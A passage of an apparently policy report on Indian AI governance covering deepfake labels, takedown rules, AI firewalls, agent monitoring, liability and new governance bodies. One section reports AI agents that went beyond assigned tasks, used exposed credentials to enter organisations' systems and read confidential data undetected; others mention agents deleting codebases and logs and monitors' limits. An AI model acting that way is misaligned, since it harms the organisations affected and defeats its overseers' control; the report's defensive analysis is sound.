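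Both tests predate the Indian rules, so compliance may have improved. The Washington Post's test was small, but it is the more revealing one because the file already contained the information when it was uploaded. The platforms only had to read and display it, which is much easier than detecting an unmarked fake.

In *Missing the Mark*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined how ready 50 widely used AI image generators were for European law and found that only 38 per cent had adequate machine-readable marking and only 18 per cent had visible labels for deepfakes. AI Frontiers reports that the EU and California now both require provenance information, which should help India, since a company that has built the system for one market can switch it on in another.

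MeitY could measure compliance cheaply. A small team could upload a few hundred marked files to each large platform every month, some untouched and some compressed or cropped, and publish the share that appeared with a label. Without figures like these, the public can't tell a platform that strips every record from one that preserves them.

Labelling only 30 per cent of synthetic media might be worse for some viewers than labelling none. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made readers think the other false headlines were more accurate. Viewers who get used to labels on AI videos could likewise come to trust unlabelled fakes more.

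### Continuous labels

MeitY has changed its requirements for the visible label more than once. DW reported that the ministry's October 2025 draft required a label covering at least 10 per cent of the display area, or 10 per cent of the length of an audio recording. The law firm AZB & Partners (2025) objected that such overlays were unsuited to memes, moving graphics and text displays, and that fixed thresholds were premature while watermarking and provenance standards were still developing. The final rules required only "prominent visibility".

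On 21 April 2026, two months after those rules took effect, MeitY proposed replacing "prominent visibility". The label would need "continuous and clearly visible display" throughout the content, according to ThePrint's *Govt pitches continuous on-screen label for AI-generated content* (2026). A notice in the opening seconds would no longer be enough. The public had until 7 May to comment. The ministry appears not to have finalised the change by early December 2026, so the original wording remains the standard.

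The proposal would fix a weakness, since anyone can cut the first three seconds from a video, but they could still crop the edge of the picture. It would also treat a two-hour film with realistic AI scenery much like a fake news clip, and it adds nothing about metadata, which investigators would use to trace a file.

MeitY added the proposal to a package of draft amendments from 30 March that also contains a more important change. Under a new rule 3(4), an intermediary would have to follow the ministry's advisories, codes of practice and guidelines to keep its protection under section 79. Each of these documents would have to be in writing, specify its legal basis and be consistent with the Act. On 22 August, Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) reported that the ministry might issue this rule separately from the rest.

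In March 2024, MeitY told platforms in an advisory to get the government's permission before offering unreliable or under-tested AI models in India. Start-ups protested, and the ministry dropped the demand two weeks later. Companies could treat that advisory as a request, but under the draft rule, ignoring a similar one could make a platform liable for what its users post. Officials still use advisories often. In one from November 2026, they asked streaming services and news sites to take more care in nine areas, including AI-generated content and the time-stamping of visuals, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre asks OTT platforms, news sites to time-stamp visuals* (2026).

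### Fast removal and free expression

The strongest objections concern removal, and three organisations had raised them in court before the 2026 rules existed. The Editors Guild of India challenged a 2023 amendment that would have let a government unit label reports about the government's own business as false. Platforms that kept such reports online risked losing their protection under section 79. The Bombay High Court struck the amendment down in September 2024. The draft rule on advisories would also put section 79 protection at risk, and critics quoted by ThePrint object that it could make platforms liable for ignoring instructions that neither Parliament nor a court has examined.

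DIGIPUB, an association of online news publishers, sought to join a case that X Corp, the owner of the social network X, brought in the Karnataka High Court. Officials can have posts removed under section 69A, which has a formal procedure and limited grounds, or by sending a notice under section 79(3)(b), which is simpler. According to the government's National e-Governance Division (NeGD), X argued that only section 69A had proper safeguards. The court dismissed X's petition in September 2025, and X appealed. Platforms must now obey section 79(3)(b) notices within three hours, which makes the case considerably more important. The draft amendments would also extend the government's oversight of digital news to posts about current affairs by ordinary users.

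The Software Freedom Law Centre, a digital rights group in Delhi, has focused on people whose posts are removed. In 2025 it petitioned the Supreme Court over blocking orders that the government carries out without notifying the author, who then has no practical way to object.

Short deadlines make all three complaints more serious. If a satirist posts an AI-generated video of a minister dancing on a collapsed bridge and an official sends a notice calling it deceptive, a lawyer has only three hours to decide whether a court would agree. That is especially hard at night or in a language the platform's staff do not read. Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, describes the worry that platforms will rely on automated systems and remove parody, satire and political comment.

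The incentives also favour removal. A platform that leaves up an unlawful video may lose its protection under section 79. Under the amended rules, a platform keeps that protection when it removes content in compliance with them, even if it uses automated tools. A wrongful removal therefore carries almost no legal risk, and a cautious company will comply before checking whether the removal is justified, if it checks at all.

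The government replies that speed is necessary. Officials told Singh that 36 hours was too long once content had gone viral, which is hard to dispute for sexual deepfakes and investment fraud. The government also says it has added safeguards. Digital India's *Government notifies amendments to Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, 2021* presents an October 2025 change as improving transparency and accountability. The change restricted the power to send notices to senior officials, who must give reasons and identify the material, and required a monthly review by an even more senior official. Most recently, a MeitY advisory asks platforms to share takedown notices with the affected users, along with the action taken and the alleged violation, as Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reported on 2 December.

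These safeguards are useful but leave gaps. The monthly review is internal to the government and comes long after the post has been removed. The December advisory does not cover section 69A orders, which are the subject of the Software Freedom Law Centre's petition. The advisory is also not binding, and the draft rule that would make it binding is the one that worries free-speech groups. A direct amendment requiring notice to users would be better, since it would give people that right without giving the ministry a general power to issue instructions.

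The rules now set a single three-hour limit for all official notices, but they could vary it by kind of content. A two-hour limit is easy to defend for intimate images, where the harm is severe and mistakes are relatively easy to correct. For political material, platforms could have three hours to add a prominent warning and longer to decide on removal, with a quick appeal to someone outside the government.

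People with money can go to court instead. *The Digital Mirage* (Kashyap, 2025) found critical gaps in Indian law on deepfakes, and judges have filled some of them by recognising a person's right to control the use of their name, face and voice. On 21 April 2026 the Delhi High Court barred defendants from using AI tools and deepfakes to exploit the image, voice and gestures of the Telugu film star Allu Arjun, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. The court made the order without hearing the defendants, which is quick but has some of the same risks for satire as an official notice. A schoolteacher whose neighbour has made a fake video of her can seldom afford such a case, so she has to use the platform's complaint form and rely on someone reading it within two hours.

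## Safeguards for running models and AI agents

The last two of the white paper's five stages, safe inference and trusted agents, cover how to control a model while people are using it. Jain, Thakur and Agarwal want what DSCI's summary calls "AI firewalls" to screen a model's inputs and outputs, and they want operators to monitor the system as it runs. For agents, they add limits on what each one may do and logs of what it did, according to Independent Directors Databank. People would still supervise critical decisions.

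### Screening requests and answers

An AI firewall is usually a second, smaller model that reads each request before the main model does. It scores the request from 0 (harmless) to 1 (certainly harmful), and the operator chooses a threshold, say 0.8. A request for a bread recipe might score 0.01 and pass. A request for help forging a land deed might score 0.93, in which case the software refuses it or sends it to a human reviewer. Another filter checks the answer, because an innocent question can still lead a model to give out someone's telephone number. Software can also apply simple rules, such as recognising a 12-digit Aadhaar number by its format and blanking it out.

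As with deepfake detectors, a stricter setting also causes more false alarms, and these add up in a large service. Suppose a service handles one million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its filter catches 95 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. The filter raises 10,940 alerts a day, of which only 950 are correct, and misses 50 harmful requests. If a reviewer needs two minutes for each alert, the operator has to employ about 46 full-time reviewers.

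| Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Alerts a day | Correct alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 10,940 | 950 | 9% |
| 99% | 1% | 10,980 | 990 | 9% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 1,949 | 950 | 49% |

Catching more harmful requests barely raises the share of alerts that are correct, whereas cutting false alarms to a tenth raises it to about half. One way to cut false alarms is to run a slower, more careful filter on the flagged requests only. If it dismisses 90 per cent of the false alarms and keeps 95 per cent of the correct alerts, reviewers get about 1,900 alerts, of which some 900 are correct. However, nearly 100 harmful requests then get through instead of 50. The gain depends on the second filter making different mistakes from the first.

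An operator can avoid paying reviewers by having the software refuse every flagged request, but users would then have 9,990 harmless requests refused each day. Some would come from people with urgent reasons to ask, such as a nurse checking what dose of a drug is fatal. Filters probably make more errors in languages with little training text, so an Indian operator should measure both error rates separately in each language it serves.

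People also find ways past filters. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and five cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand expect input controls to only "partially mitigate" many common risks.

### Monitoring a chain of actions

A filter that checks one message at a time can miss a mistake that becomes visible only over a series of actions. An industry leader told Mohanty (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, that the damage an agent may do can be understood as the probability of error multiplied by the number of steps. Multiplying is a fair approximation for short tasks. More exactly, if each step goes wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in *n* steps is

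1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

An agent with a 2 per cent error rate per step has an 18 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in ten steps and a 64 per cent chance in fifty. Not all mistakes are easy to undo. Another executive told Mohanty about erroneous agents that deleted a company's entire production codebase.

Runtime monitoring is meant to keep an agent's first mistake from leading to others. If an agent that answers customers' questions starts reading payroll files, the monitor can pause it or withdraw some of its permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise operators to monitor an agent's internal processes as well as its inputs and outputs. They also concede that agents can work faster than people can watch, and that a tool may act outside the part of the system the operator monitors.

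False alarms are a problem here too. The Press Information Bureau reports that UPI handled more than 21 billion transactions in December 2025, or about 680 million a day. If agents made 1 per cent of these payments, and a monitor wrongly blocked 1 per cent of the agents' payments, about 68,000 legitimate payments would fail every day. So a monitor for payments has to be far more accurate than one for a chatbot, or cover only unusual payments.

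### An agent that applies for a pension

To see how the controls on agents work, suppose a widow asks an agent on her phone to apply for a state pension and pay a ₹50 fee through UPI. The agent has to fetch two documents from DigiLocker, fill in and submit a form, and make the payment.

The agent first needs its own identity. If it logs in with the widow's password, the pension office cannot tell its actions from hers. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys, listing it in a registry of trusted agents, and refusing any agent not on the list. The office could then identify which company's agent was acting, and for which applicant.

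The next safeguard is limited permissions. Hers could let the agent read those two documents, submit one form, and pay up to ₹50 to the pension office, all within 24 hours. The agent could not extend these permissions itself, and DigiLocker, the pension office and the bank would each check them at every request. The six agencies use an imaginary purchasing agent to show what can happen without such limits and checks. Its owner gives it broad access to finance systems and email, and reviews that access only once, at the start. An attacker who takes over one minor tool connected to the agent can then change contracts and approve payments.

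Narrow permissions also make up for some of the filters' weaknesses. If a fraudulent website tricks the widow's agent into trying to send ₹5,000 to a stranger, the bank refuses the payment even if no filter detected the fraud, because the amount and the recipient are both outside the permission. The bank doesn't have to judge the agent's intentions. The white paper's approach works best in cases like this, where software can check both conditions exactly.

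An agent can still make mistakes within its permissions, so it should stop for approval before doing anything hard to reverse. The widow could approve the form before the agent submits it and the payment before it leaves her account. She needs to see in concrete terms what the agent is about to do, such as "monthly income: ₹1,500", because instructions can be ambiguous. Mohanty gives the example of a user who asks an agent to delete emails from the past month and from one particular person. The user may have meant only that person's emails from the past month, but the agent may delete everything from the past month and everything from that person. A prompt reading "delete 4,300 emails" would give the user a chance to notice the misunderstanding.

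Too many approval prompts defeat their purpose, and Mohanty's interviewees compared them to cookie pop-ups, which people dismiss without reading. Many companies told him they would reserve human intervention for "high-stakes decisions". That seems right for a pension claim, where one approval for the form and one for the payment are probably enough. But a company that wants its agent to feel effortless has a reason to classify very little as high-stakes, so the pension office should decide which decisions count as high-stakes for its own forms.

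The last control is the log. To make it tamper-evident, the software computes a hash of each entry together with the hash before it:

hash of entry *i* = H(entry *i*, hash of entry *i* − 1)

If someone later changes the income in the third entry, the third hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate all the hashes, so the software should regularly send the latest one to someone else, such as the pension office. The agent should not be able to edit the log. In another of the six agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs software updates deletes a company's firewall logs because a user without the proper authority asks it to and its permissions allow it.

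Mohanty recommends linked records of this kind for agents, building on the "AI Chain" that iSPIRT proposed for training data. He thinks establishing what an agent did, and in what order, is more urgent than establishing why. A log can show that the agent entered the wrong income even if it doesn't show the reason, and that is often enough to correct the form.

Complete logs can be long and repetitive. The widow's log would also contain her income and her husband's death certificate, so the log itself would be sensitive data. The software could store a hash of each document instead of the document, and an auditor could later use the hash to confirm which version the agent used.

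Even with these measures, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". By that standard, a welfare department could let an agent remind pension applicants about missing documents but should not yet let one decide who gets paid, because pension applications are sensitive and a mistake could leave an applicant without an income.

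### Agents inside Indian systems

On 15 October 2026 CERT-In, the national computer emergency team, issued an advisory on attacks by AI agents and rated it critical. According to CERT-In's *Advisories* page, AI companies had told the team that their models had reached the live systems of Indian organisations during research and evaluation on the internet. The agents went beyond their assigned tasks and read business records, including personal data and confidential material. They got in with credentials exposed in places such as public code repositories. None of the affected organisations noticed the access, and they learned of it only because the AI companies later reviewed the activity and voluntarily disclosed it.

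These cases give little support for relying on instructions to keep an agent within bounds. A server that accepts any valid credential will let an agent in even if its task description doesn't call for access. The widow's ₹50 limit works because her bank enforces it. If the bank's passwords were on a public website, a limit on one agent would do little to protect her account from another. Incident reports can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave, because companies don't report the runs that went well. But detection failed in every disclosed case, which is a bad sign for runtime monitoring by ordinary organisations. After-the-fact review worked better, although it depended on the companies' willingness to admit what had happened.

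CERT-In also found criminals using freely available agent tools to attack Indian organisations for money. The white paper's controls would not restrain these agents, because their operators have no reason to install the controls. In one campaign, the time between the attackers' first access and the final damage fell from days to a few hours, so a reviewer who reads the alerts each morning may be too late. Organisations that fixed only part of the problem suffered larger attacks within days. The weaknesses were conventional, though, so well-known security measures would have helped.

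Reports of earlier agent incidents had already renewed India's debate about binding oversight and independent testing, according to Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026).

### Who is responsible for a mistake

Suppose the widow's form gives her monthly income as ₹15,000 instead of ₹1,500, and the pension office rejects her. One company developed the underlying model, a start-up built the pension agent, and a third firm supplied the tool that reads scanned documents. If the log shows that the tool returned 15,000, the tool provider made the error. If the tool returned 1,500 and the model copied it wrongly, the error began in the developer's model, but the start-up could have checked the form against the document before submitting it. The widow also pressed "approve", perhaps without being able to read the form clearly.

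Mohanty, lead writer of the 2025 Guidelines, calls liability the most contested issue in governing agents. The large model developers he interviewed want responsibility to lie "closest to where the agentic action is being performed", which usually means with the deployer, here the start-up. They say they can see little of what happens in customers' systems and that their contracts restrict them from looking. Deployers reply that developers design the guardrails and decide how customers may use the model. Both arguments have some merit, because the developer knows more about the model and the deployer more about the task.

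JSA's *India Artificial Intelligence Governance Guidelines* (2025), a law firm briefing, explains that the 2025 Guidelines favour graded liability, which depends on a firm's function and the level of risk. That is a reasonable way to divide the final bill, but it leaves unclear whom the widow should approach first. The Reserve Bank's 2025 report on AI in finance takes a simpler approach for its own sector, in which a bank or other regulated firm should remain liable for its customers' losses. The bank can then try to recover the money from its suppliers, and the customer would not have to work out which of three companies' software had failed.

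The objection is that a small deployer may have to pay for a large developer's mistake, particularly if the developer's standard contract limits its liability. One researcher told Mohanty that "the last person holding the bag should not automatically be held responsible". Better logs would help the deployer prove where the error began, if its contracts require the other firms to share their logs. Mondaq's *CERT-In's AI Cybersecurity Blueprint* describes official advice that would support this. CERT-In wants organisations to assess their vendors, write controls into contracts, and keep an "AI bill of materials", a list of an AI system's components.

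Even a complete log may not be enough to identify a single culprit. Mohanty imagines a bank where one agent checks new customers' identities, another approves credit and a third transfers money. A foreign attacker exploits a weakness in the identity agent and creates accounts for people who do not exist. The credit agent accepts the identity check, the payment agent accepts the credit decision, and the money leaves the country before anyone notices. The credit and payment agents both follow their rules. The bank's mistake was to let each of them rely on the previous agent without doing its own checks, and only the bank could have seen this.

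Indian lawyers are mostly trying to fit such cases into existing law. In May, Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) described agentic AI in India as still emerging. On 30 October the Data Security Council of India released a guide to liability for agents. Deccan Chronicle's *DSCI Releases India-Focused AI Liability Guide for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the guide applies established legal doctrines to systems with several vendors and proposes no new standards. Rediff's *DSCI Releases India-Focused AI Liability Guide For Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a discussion paper open to industry comments. Companies can use the guide when they negotiate contracts, but it does not bind courts. The Reserve Bank's position covers only the firms it regulates, so it could help a bank customer but not a widow whose pension claim went wrong.

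## The AI Governance Group and its expert committee

The white paper proposes an AI Governance Group (AIGG) to deal with gaps and overlaps between authorities such as the Reserve Bank and a pension office. The Principal Scientific Adviser would chair the group, and a Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) would advise it. The government created both bodies in April 2026, but it changed the main group's name and chair, added economic tasks and left out the regulators.

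### The bodies in the white paper

Jain, Thakur and Agarwal want the AI Governance Group (AIGG) to address "the current fragmentation in governance and operational processes", as quoted in Lokmat Times' *India unveils "techno-legal" AI governance framework to balance innovation and risk* (2026). The group would coordinate ministries, regulators and advisory bodies, set uniform standards, look for gaps in regulation and recommend changes to the law. According to DT Next, the three expect AI to keep spreading faster than safeguards until the new mechanisms work at scale.

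Uniform standards matter more in a techno-legal system than under ordinary regulation. Suppose a lender finances hospital treatment, and the financial and health authorities require slightly different formats for recording a patient's consent. A clerk can handle both, but software built for one will reject the other, so the lender has to build two systems or persuade the authorities to agree.

TPEC would be part of MeitY and include experts in law, public policy, machine learning, AI safety and cybersecurity. It would brief the AIGG on new AI capabilities and on policy in other countries.

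Almost all of this came from the 2025 Guidelines, in which MeitY's committee had proposed both bodies under the same names and with the same chair for the AIGG. Although the committee wanted a small, permanent group that could make decisions, it suggested 14 member institutions, half of them regulators or similar bodies. The white paper mainly added a role for the AIGG in techno-legal standards. It also listed AI safety and cybersecurity among TPEC's fields, where the Guidelines had listed public administration and national security.

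The office that published the white paper was therefore recommending its own head as chair. But he already had part of the role. Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, reported that the government had asked his office to consult ministries and give "strategic guidance" on AI regulation. The AIGG would have made that assignment a permanent post supported by a committee.

### The bodies the government created

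In February 2026, the Press Information Bureau still listed the AI Governance Group among India's new institutions. On 13 April, five months after the Guidelines and less than three months after the white paper, MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026) set up the AIGEG. The government announced it three days later as the "apex inter-ministerial body" for AI governance, according to Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw*.

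| | AIGG, as the 2025 Guidelines proposed it | AIGEG, as MeitY created it |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Principal Scientific Adviser | IT minister, with the junior IT minister as vice-chair |
| Ministries and departments | IT, Home Affairs, External Affairs, Science and Technology, Telecommunications | IT, Science and Technology, Telecommunications, Economic Affairs |
| Regulators and similar bodies | Telecom, competition and data protection regulators; Reserve Bank, SEBI, medical research council, University Grants Commission | None |
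| Advisers | NITI Aayog, Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser | NITI Aayog's chief executive, Principal Scientific Adviser, Chief Economic Adviser |
| Security | Home Affairs | National Security Council Secretariat |
| Tasks | Coordinating policy, overseeing national initiatives, studying risks and legal gaps | The same, plus three tasks on deployment and jobs |
| Powers | Issuing guidelines; studying the need for legal amendments | The same |

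Three of the AIGEG's ten members are from MeitY: its two ministers and its secretary, who convenes the group. Leaving out the regulators made the group smaller, as MeitY's committee had wanted, but it means the group lacks the people who enforce most of the rules.

MeitY created the AIGEG by office memorandum, an internal government instruction that does not bind companies. The memorandum allows the group to issue guidelines but not to overrule a ministry or regulator. It does not provide a budget, set a timetable for meetings or require the group to publish anything. Vaishnaw approved the memorandum himself, and a later IT minister could presumably change the membership just as easily, whereas an Act of Parliament would have taken longer to pass but been harder to undo.

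MeitY took the AIGEG's six governance tasks almost word for word from the Guidelines. The tasks leave out techno-legal controls and uniform standards, which the white paper had added to the design. The AIGEG could still work on such standards under its general duty to coordinate policy, but it has no specific instruction to do so.

MeitY created TPEC on the same day through a memorandum, *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026). Digital India's *Government Constitutes Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* describes it as a standing body, so it should outlast any single report. Its tasks follow the Guidelines closely, and its role in the memorandum is still to advise the "AI Governance Group", the name MeitY had just dropped.

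### Jobs, and when to deploy AI

The word "Economic" in the new name comes from the Economic Survey, the finance ministry's annual review of the economy, prepared by the Chief Economic Adviser's office. IndiaAI's *Government of India constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group* attributes the idea of an apex body to both the Survey and the Guidelines. According to KNN India, a news service for small businesses, the Survey called for a coordinating authority to balance fast AI adoption against the state of the labour market and social stability.

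MeitY turned this into three tasks. The AIGEG is to work with industry and others on a ten-year plan for deploying AI that covers which jobs AI will affect, where those jobs are, and how far AI will replace or help workers. It is also to sort uses of AI into categories such as "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", and to assess effects on employment in advance and plan for the workers who lose out.

Whether AI replaces workers depends on demand as well as on the technology. Suppose a call centre has 100 workers who each handle 50 calls a day, and an AI assistant raises that to 80. If the centre still receives 5,000 calls a day, it needs only 63 workers, but it would need all 100 if lower prices brought in 60 per cent more calls. A forecast based only on what the software can do would leave out demand, so the Chief Economic Adviser is a sensible addition to the group.

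Under the memorandum, the group should take into account informal work, differences in skill and differences between regions. These make the group's work much harder in India than in a country where most workers are on a payroll. An accounting firm's records will show if it stops hiring trainees, but a street typist who fills in government forms for a fee may lose her customers to a chatbot without appearing in any company's figures. The benefits may also be concentrated in a few places. According to OpenAI figures reported by IAPP, ten cities with less than a tenth of India's population have about half of the country's ChatGPT users.

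Sorting AI uses is the most original of the three tasks. The AIGEG is to judge readiness by whether data is available, people have the skills, the law is in place, and the labour market can adjust. A tool that identifies crop diseases from photographs might qualify for "deploy", because there are plenty of photographs and few farmers now pay a specialist to do this. A system that reads chest X-rays might need a pilot in hospitals with radiologists who can check its answers. The group might defer a plan to automate a state's entire telephone helpline until the workers could find other jobs.

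The four criteria leave out how often a system makes mistakes and how those mistakes affect people. For Samagra Vedika, Telangana had plenty of data, a company able to build the system, and control of its own welfare schemes. The system probably threatened few jobs, so it might have qualified for "deploy" on readiness alone, despite mistakes like the one in Bismillah Bee's case. The AIGEG could read "legal frameworks" broadly enough to include a right to notice and a hearing, but a separate test of error rates on real applicants would be safer.

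The effect of a label is also unclear, because the memorandum attaches no consequences to "defer" and a private company could ignore the label. The government could still use the labels to decide what it buys and funds. Aryan (2026) reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* that senior officials expected the AIGEG to direct most funding to a small number of uses in healthcare, agriculture and education, with measurable results within 12 to 18 months. That deadline favours projects whose results can be counted quickly. Within a year, a hospital can count the X-rays its software has read, but a school may need several years to find out whether an AI tutor has helped its pupils.

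### A credit model and three regulators

Credit scoring shows how much the missing regulators matter. Suppose one company sells eight of the ten main lenders in a state a model that scores applicants on their repayment histories and mobile phone records. The model gives a low score to a shopkeeper who tops up her phone irregularly, and all eight lenders refuse her a loan.

Her case raises questions for three authorities:

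- **The Reserve Bank** would ask whether the lenders were open about the automated decision and had her consent for it.
- **The Data Protection Board** would ask whether she had agreed to the use of her phone records to judge her credit.
- **The Competition Commission** would ask whether eight lenders with the same model are still competing for her business, and whether the software company has too much power over them.

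The three could easily disagree. The Reserve Bank of India's *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025) called for tolerance of first-time or one-off errors by AI in finance, as the 2025 Guidelines note, but the Data Protection Board will be able to impose heavy fines. If a bank admits a mistake to the Reserve Bank, the Board may therefore be able to use the admission as evidence. Competition law adds another conflict, because giving new lenders access to repayment data would help them build rival models but also spread the shopkeeper's records more widely.

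All three authorities would have had seats on the AIGG that the Guidelines proposed. There they could have agreed who would investigate what, whether an admission to one could be used by another, and what consent record would satisfy both the Reserve Bank and the Board. Their agreement would not have been legally binding, but each could have applied it through its own rules.

The route through the AIGEG is longer, though it is fairly short for the Data Protection Board because the Board comes under MeitY. The Reserve Bank could raise the matter with the Department of Economic Affairs, a part of the finance ministry that has a seat. The Competition Commission comes under the Ministry of Corporate Affairs, which has no seat, so it would have to approach the convener or find another member to support it. The AIGEG could then ask for TPEC's advice. TPEC has no member from a competition authority,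 and the software company might well belong to one of the industry associations that have seats. If the AIGEG issued a guideline, each regulator would still decide for itself how to treat it.

The three regulators can meet without the AIGEG, but they have often worked separately. JGU, a private university in Haryana, published a discussion in which a speaker pointed out that SEBI had set up its own high-powered committee on AI while the Reserve Bank was pursuing its own approach to compliance. Even good coordination at the top would not help the shopkeeper much unless the first regulator she complained to had to pass her complaint to the others.

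### A minister or a scientific adviser in the chair

The best reason for a minister to chair the group is that he can act on its decisions. Vaishnaw can tell MeitY to draft rules under the Information Technology Act or take a bill to the cabinet, and he has to answer questions about both in Parliament. As chair, the Principal Scientific Adviser would have had to persuade a minister to do these things. The minister's advantage would grow if MeitY adopted its draft rule requiring platforms to follow the ministry's guidelines. MeitY could then issue the AIGEG's advice as its own guidelines, which would bind platforms within the limits of the Act.

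The main argument for the adviser is that he does not run a ministry with its own AI policies to defend. MeitY funds AI through the IndiaAI Mission and also writes rules for AI companies. The AIGEG's tasks include reviewing existing mechanisms for holding companies to account, many of which are MeitY's. A group with MeitY's minister as chair, his deputy as vice-chair and the ministry's secretary as convener is unlikely to conclude that MeitY's three-hour takedown limit was a mistake.

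Sood would not have been entirely neutral either, since he had promoted the techno-legal approach for more than a year. But his office is under the Cabinet Secretariat, so he could have heard a dispute between MeitY and another ministry with less at stake. He would probably also have had more time, since Vaishnaw is also responsible for railways and for information and broadcasting. The information and broadcasting ministry has its own interest in how the government regulates online news.

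On balance, a minister is the better choice of chair if the government expects to change the law, as it now seems to. The weakness is that the vice-chair comes from the same ministry. If the Principal Scientific Adviser were vice-chair instead, someone senior could question MeitY's proposals, and the minister could still carry them out.

A retired senior civil servant from Punjab thinks even an IT minister is too junior to lead India's AI governance. In ThePrint's *India's AI group is a coordination committee* (2026), he calls for a Supreme AI Council under the Prime Minister, whose decisions the AIGEG would carry out. He writes that "coordination without coercive authority produces reports, not results," and argues that the AIGEG can't compel another ministry to change its training programmes or cancel a purchase that would destroy jobs.

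He is right about the group's powers, and the labour tasks show why they matter. Retraining call-centre workers involves ministries that have no seat on the AIGEG, including education. He criticises the absence of both education and defence. (The Guidelines' list had at least included the University Grants Commission, which oversees universities.) But the Prime Minister would have to fit a council around all his other work. It would suit a few large disputes between ministries better than routine decisions, such as how lenders should record consent, which need officials who meet often and know the subject.

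### The regulators' absence

IndiaAI presents the AIGEG as a way to align policy across sectors while regulators keep their own roles. There is a reasonable argument for keeping regulators out of the group. Parliament gave bodies such as the Competition Commission their own powers so that they could decide cases on the law. A regulator that attends monthly meetings led by a minister may find it harder to rule against that minister's policy. The Data Protection Board may one day have to investigate a government department, which would be awkward if the Board's head had recently been planning AI policy with the department's secretary.

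But India has already accepted this risk in finance. Since 2010, the heads of the Reserve Bank, SEBI and other financial regulators have sat on the Financial Stability and Development Council, which the finance minister chairs. They discuss risks that affect more than one of their sectors but still decide their own cases. The AIGEG could likewise invite regulators to discuss general policy and ask them to leave when it discusses a particular company.

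Another option is a forum of regulators without a minister. Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum brings together its competition, data protection, communications and financial regulators to work on shared problems. An Indian version could handle cases like the shopkeeper's and go to the AIGEG only when the law needed changing. It would protect the regulators' independence better than giving them seats on the AIGEG would, but it would add another body to the several that already exist.

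The present arrangement has neither. IAPP's columnist reported in April that the regulators' exclusion had raised public questions about whether the new structure was complete. The exclusion is odd because the AIGEG's first task is to coordinate policy across "ministries, departments and sectoral regulators". The AIGEG can write to the regulators or invite them to a meeting, but the memorandum does not require it to do either.

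### Industry's seats on the expert committee

TPEC has six members. The MeitY secretary chairs it. Two members are academics: Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, who led the drafting of the 2025 Guidelines, and Rajat Moona, director of IIT Gandhinagar. The other three represent industry associations. NASSCOM represents software and services companies, the Data Security Council of India (DSCI) works on cybersecurity and privacy, and MAIT represents computer hardware makers. NASSCOM set up DSCI, so two of the three industry seats belong to related organisations.

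Software firms can tell the committee things the government needs to know, such as whether a proposed log would slow down their products or whether a consent check would work on a cheap phone. An association can also speak for small firms that could never send someone to Delhi. TPEC only gives advice, which the AIGEG can reject.

But half the seats is a lot, particularly as one of TPEC's tasks is to identify gaps in regulation. A company may benefit from a gap and have little reason to point it out. In the case of the rejected shopkeeper, an industry representative might sincerely believe that existing lending rules are enough, while a consumer lawyer might disagree. TPEC has no seat for a consumer organisation, a trade union or a digital rights group. This is a particular weakness when the AIGEG has to plan for job losses, because it will get advice from employers' associations but none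 from workers' organisations.

MeitY's committee had instead asked for a small group of experts with experience in fields that included law, public administration and national security. An association's representative may be less free than an expert to change their mind after hearing a good argument, because they may have to defend a position the association's members have agreed. The two professors and the secretary cover engineering and administration well. The white paper had also called for legal and AI safety expertise, but the memorandum does not reserve a seat for either, so legal expertise depends on whom the associations send.

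Another problem is that the MeitY secretary both chairs the committee that gives the advice and convenes the group that receives it. This should keep the advice practical and stop it from getting lost, but a finding that embarrassed MeitY would have to pass through its most senior civil servant twice. Publishing TPEC's advice, with a note of any member's financial interest in the subject, would reduce both this problem and the one with industry. Adding two or three members from outside government and industry would help more.

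iSPIRT has no seat of its own on either body, despite its part in nearly every earlier stage of the policy. Together with the silence of both memoranda on techno-legal controls, this suggests that MeitY wanted a general body for AI policy and did not set out to create the managers of a techno-legal system. MeitY still works with iSPIRT directly, as it did on the DEPA handbook.

### The record to December 2026

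The AIGEG does not appear to have announced a meeting, decision or publication by early December 2026, nearly eight months after MeitY created it, though it may have met in private. The clearest public account of its intentions is still what officials told Aryan in April. They expected it to push for a single legal framework for AI companies, support regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new products) and consult on which jobs were at risk. If the period for measurable results began that month, the first results are due between April and October 2027.

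MeitY and its agencies have meanwhile dealt with several subjects that fall within the group's remit. The 2025 Guidelines called for the AIGG and TPEC to study how to authenticate content and then issue guidelines. MeitY instead made labelling compulsory in February, two months before either body existed, and proposed changing the label standard eight days after creating them. CERT-In issued the October warning about AI agents that had entered Indian organisations' systems. It may be normal for ministries to act publicly while a coordinating body works in the background, but an outsider cannot tell whether the AIGEG had any part in these decisions.

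The delayed consultation paper on AI is a better test of the AIGEG and TPEC. In December, Hindustan Times linked the delay to worldwide concern about AI and encryption. The AIGEG's tasks include reviewing risks and gaps in the law, and TPEC's include briefing the AIGEG on "new and emerging capabilities". If the paper is published with their analysis, readers will be able to judge what the two bodies have added.

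## The AI Safety Institute

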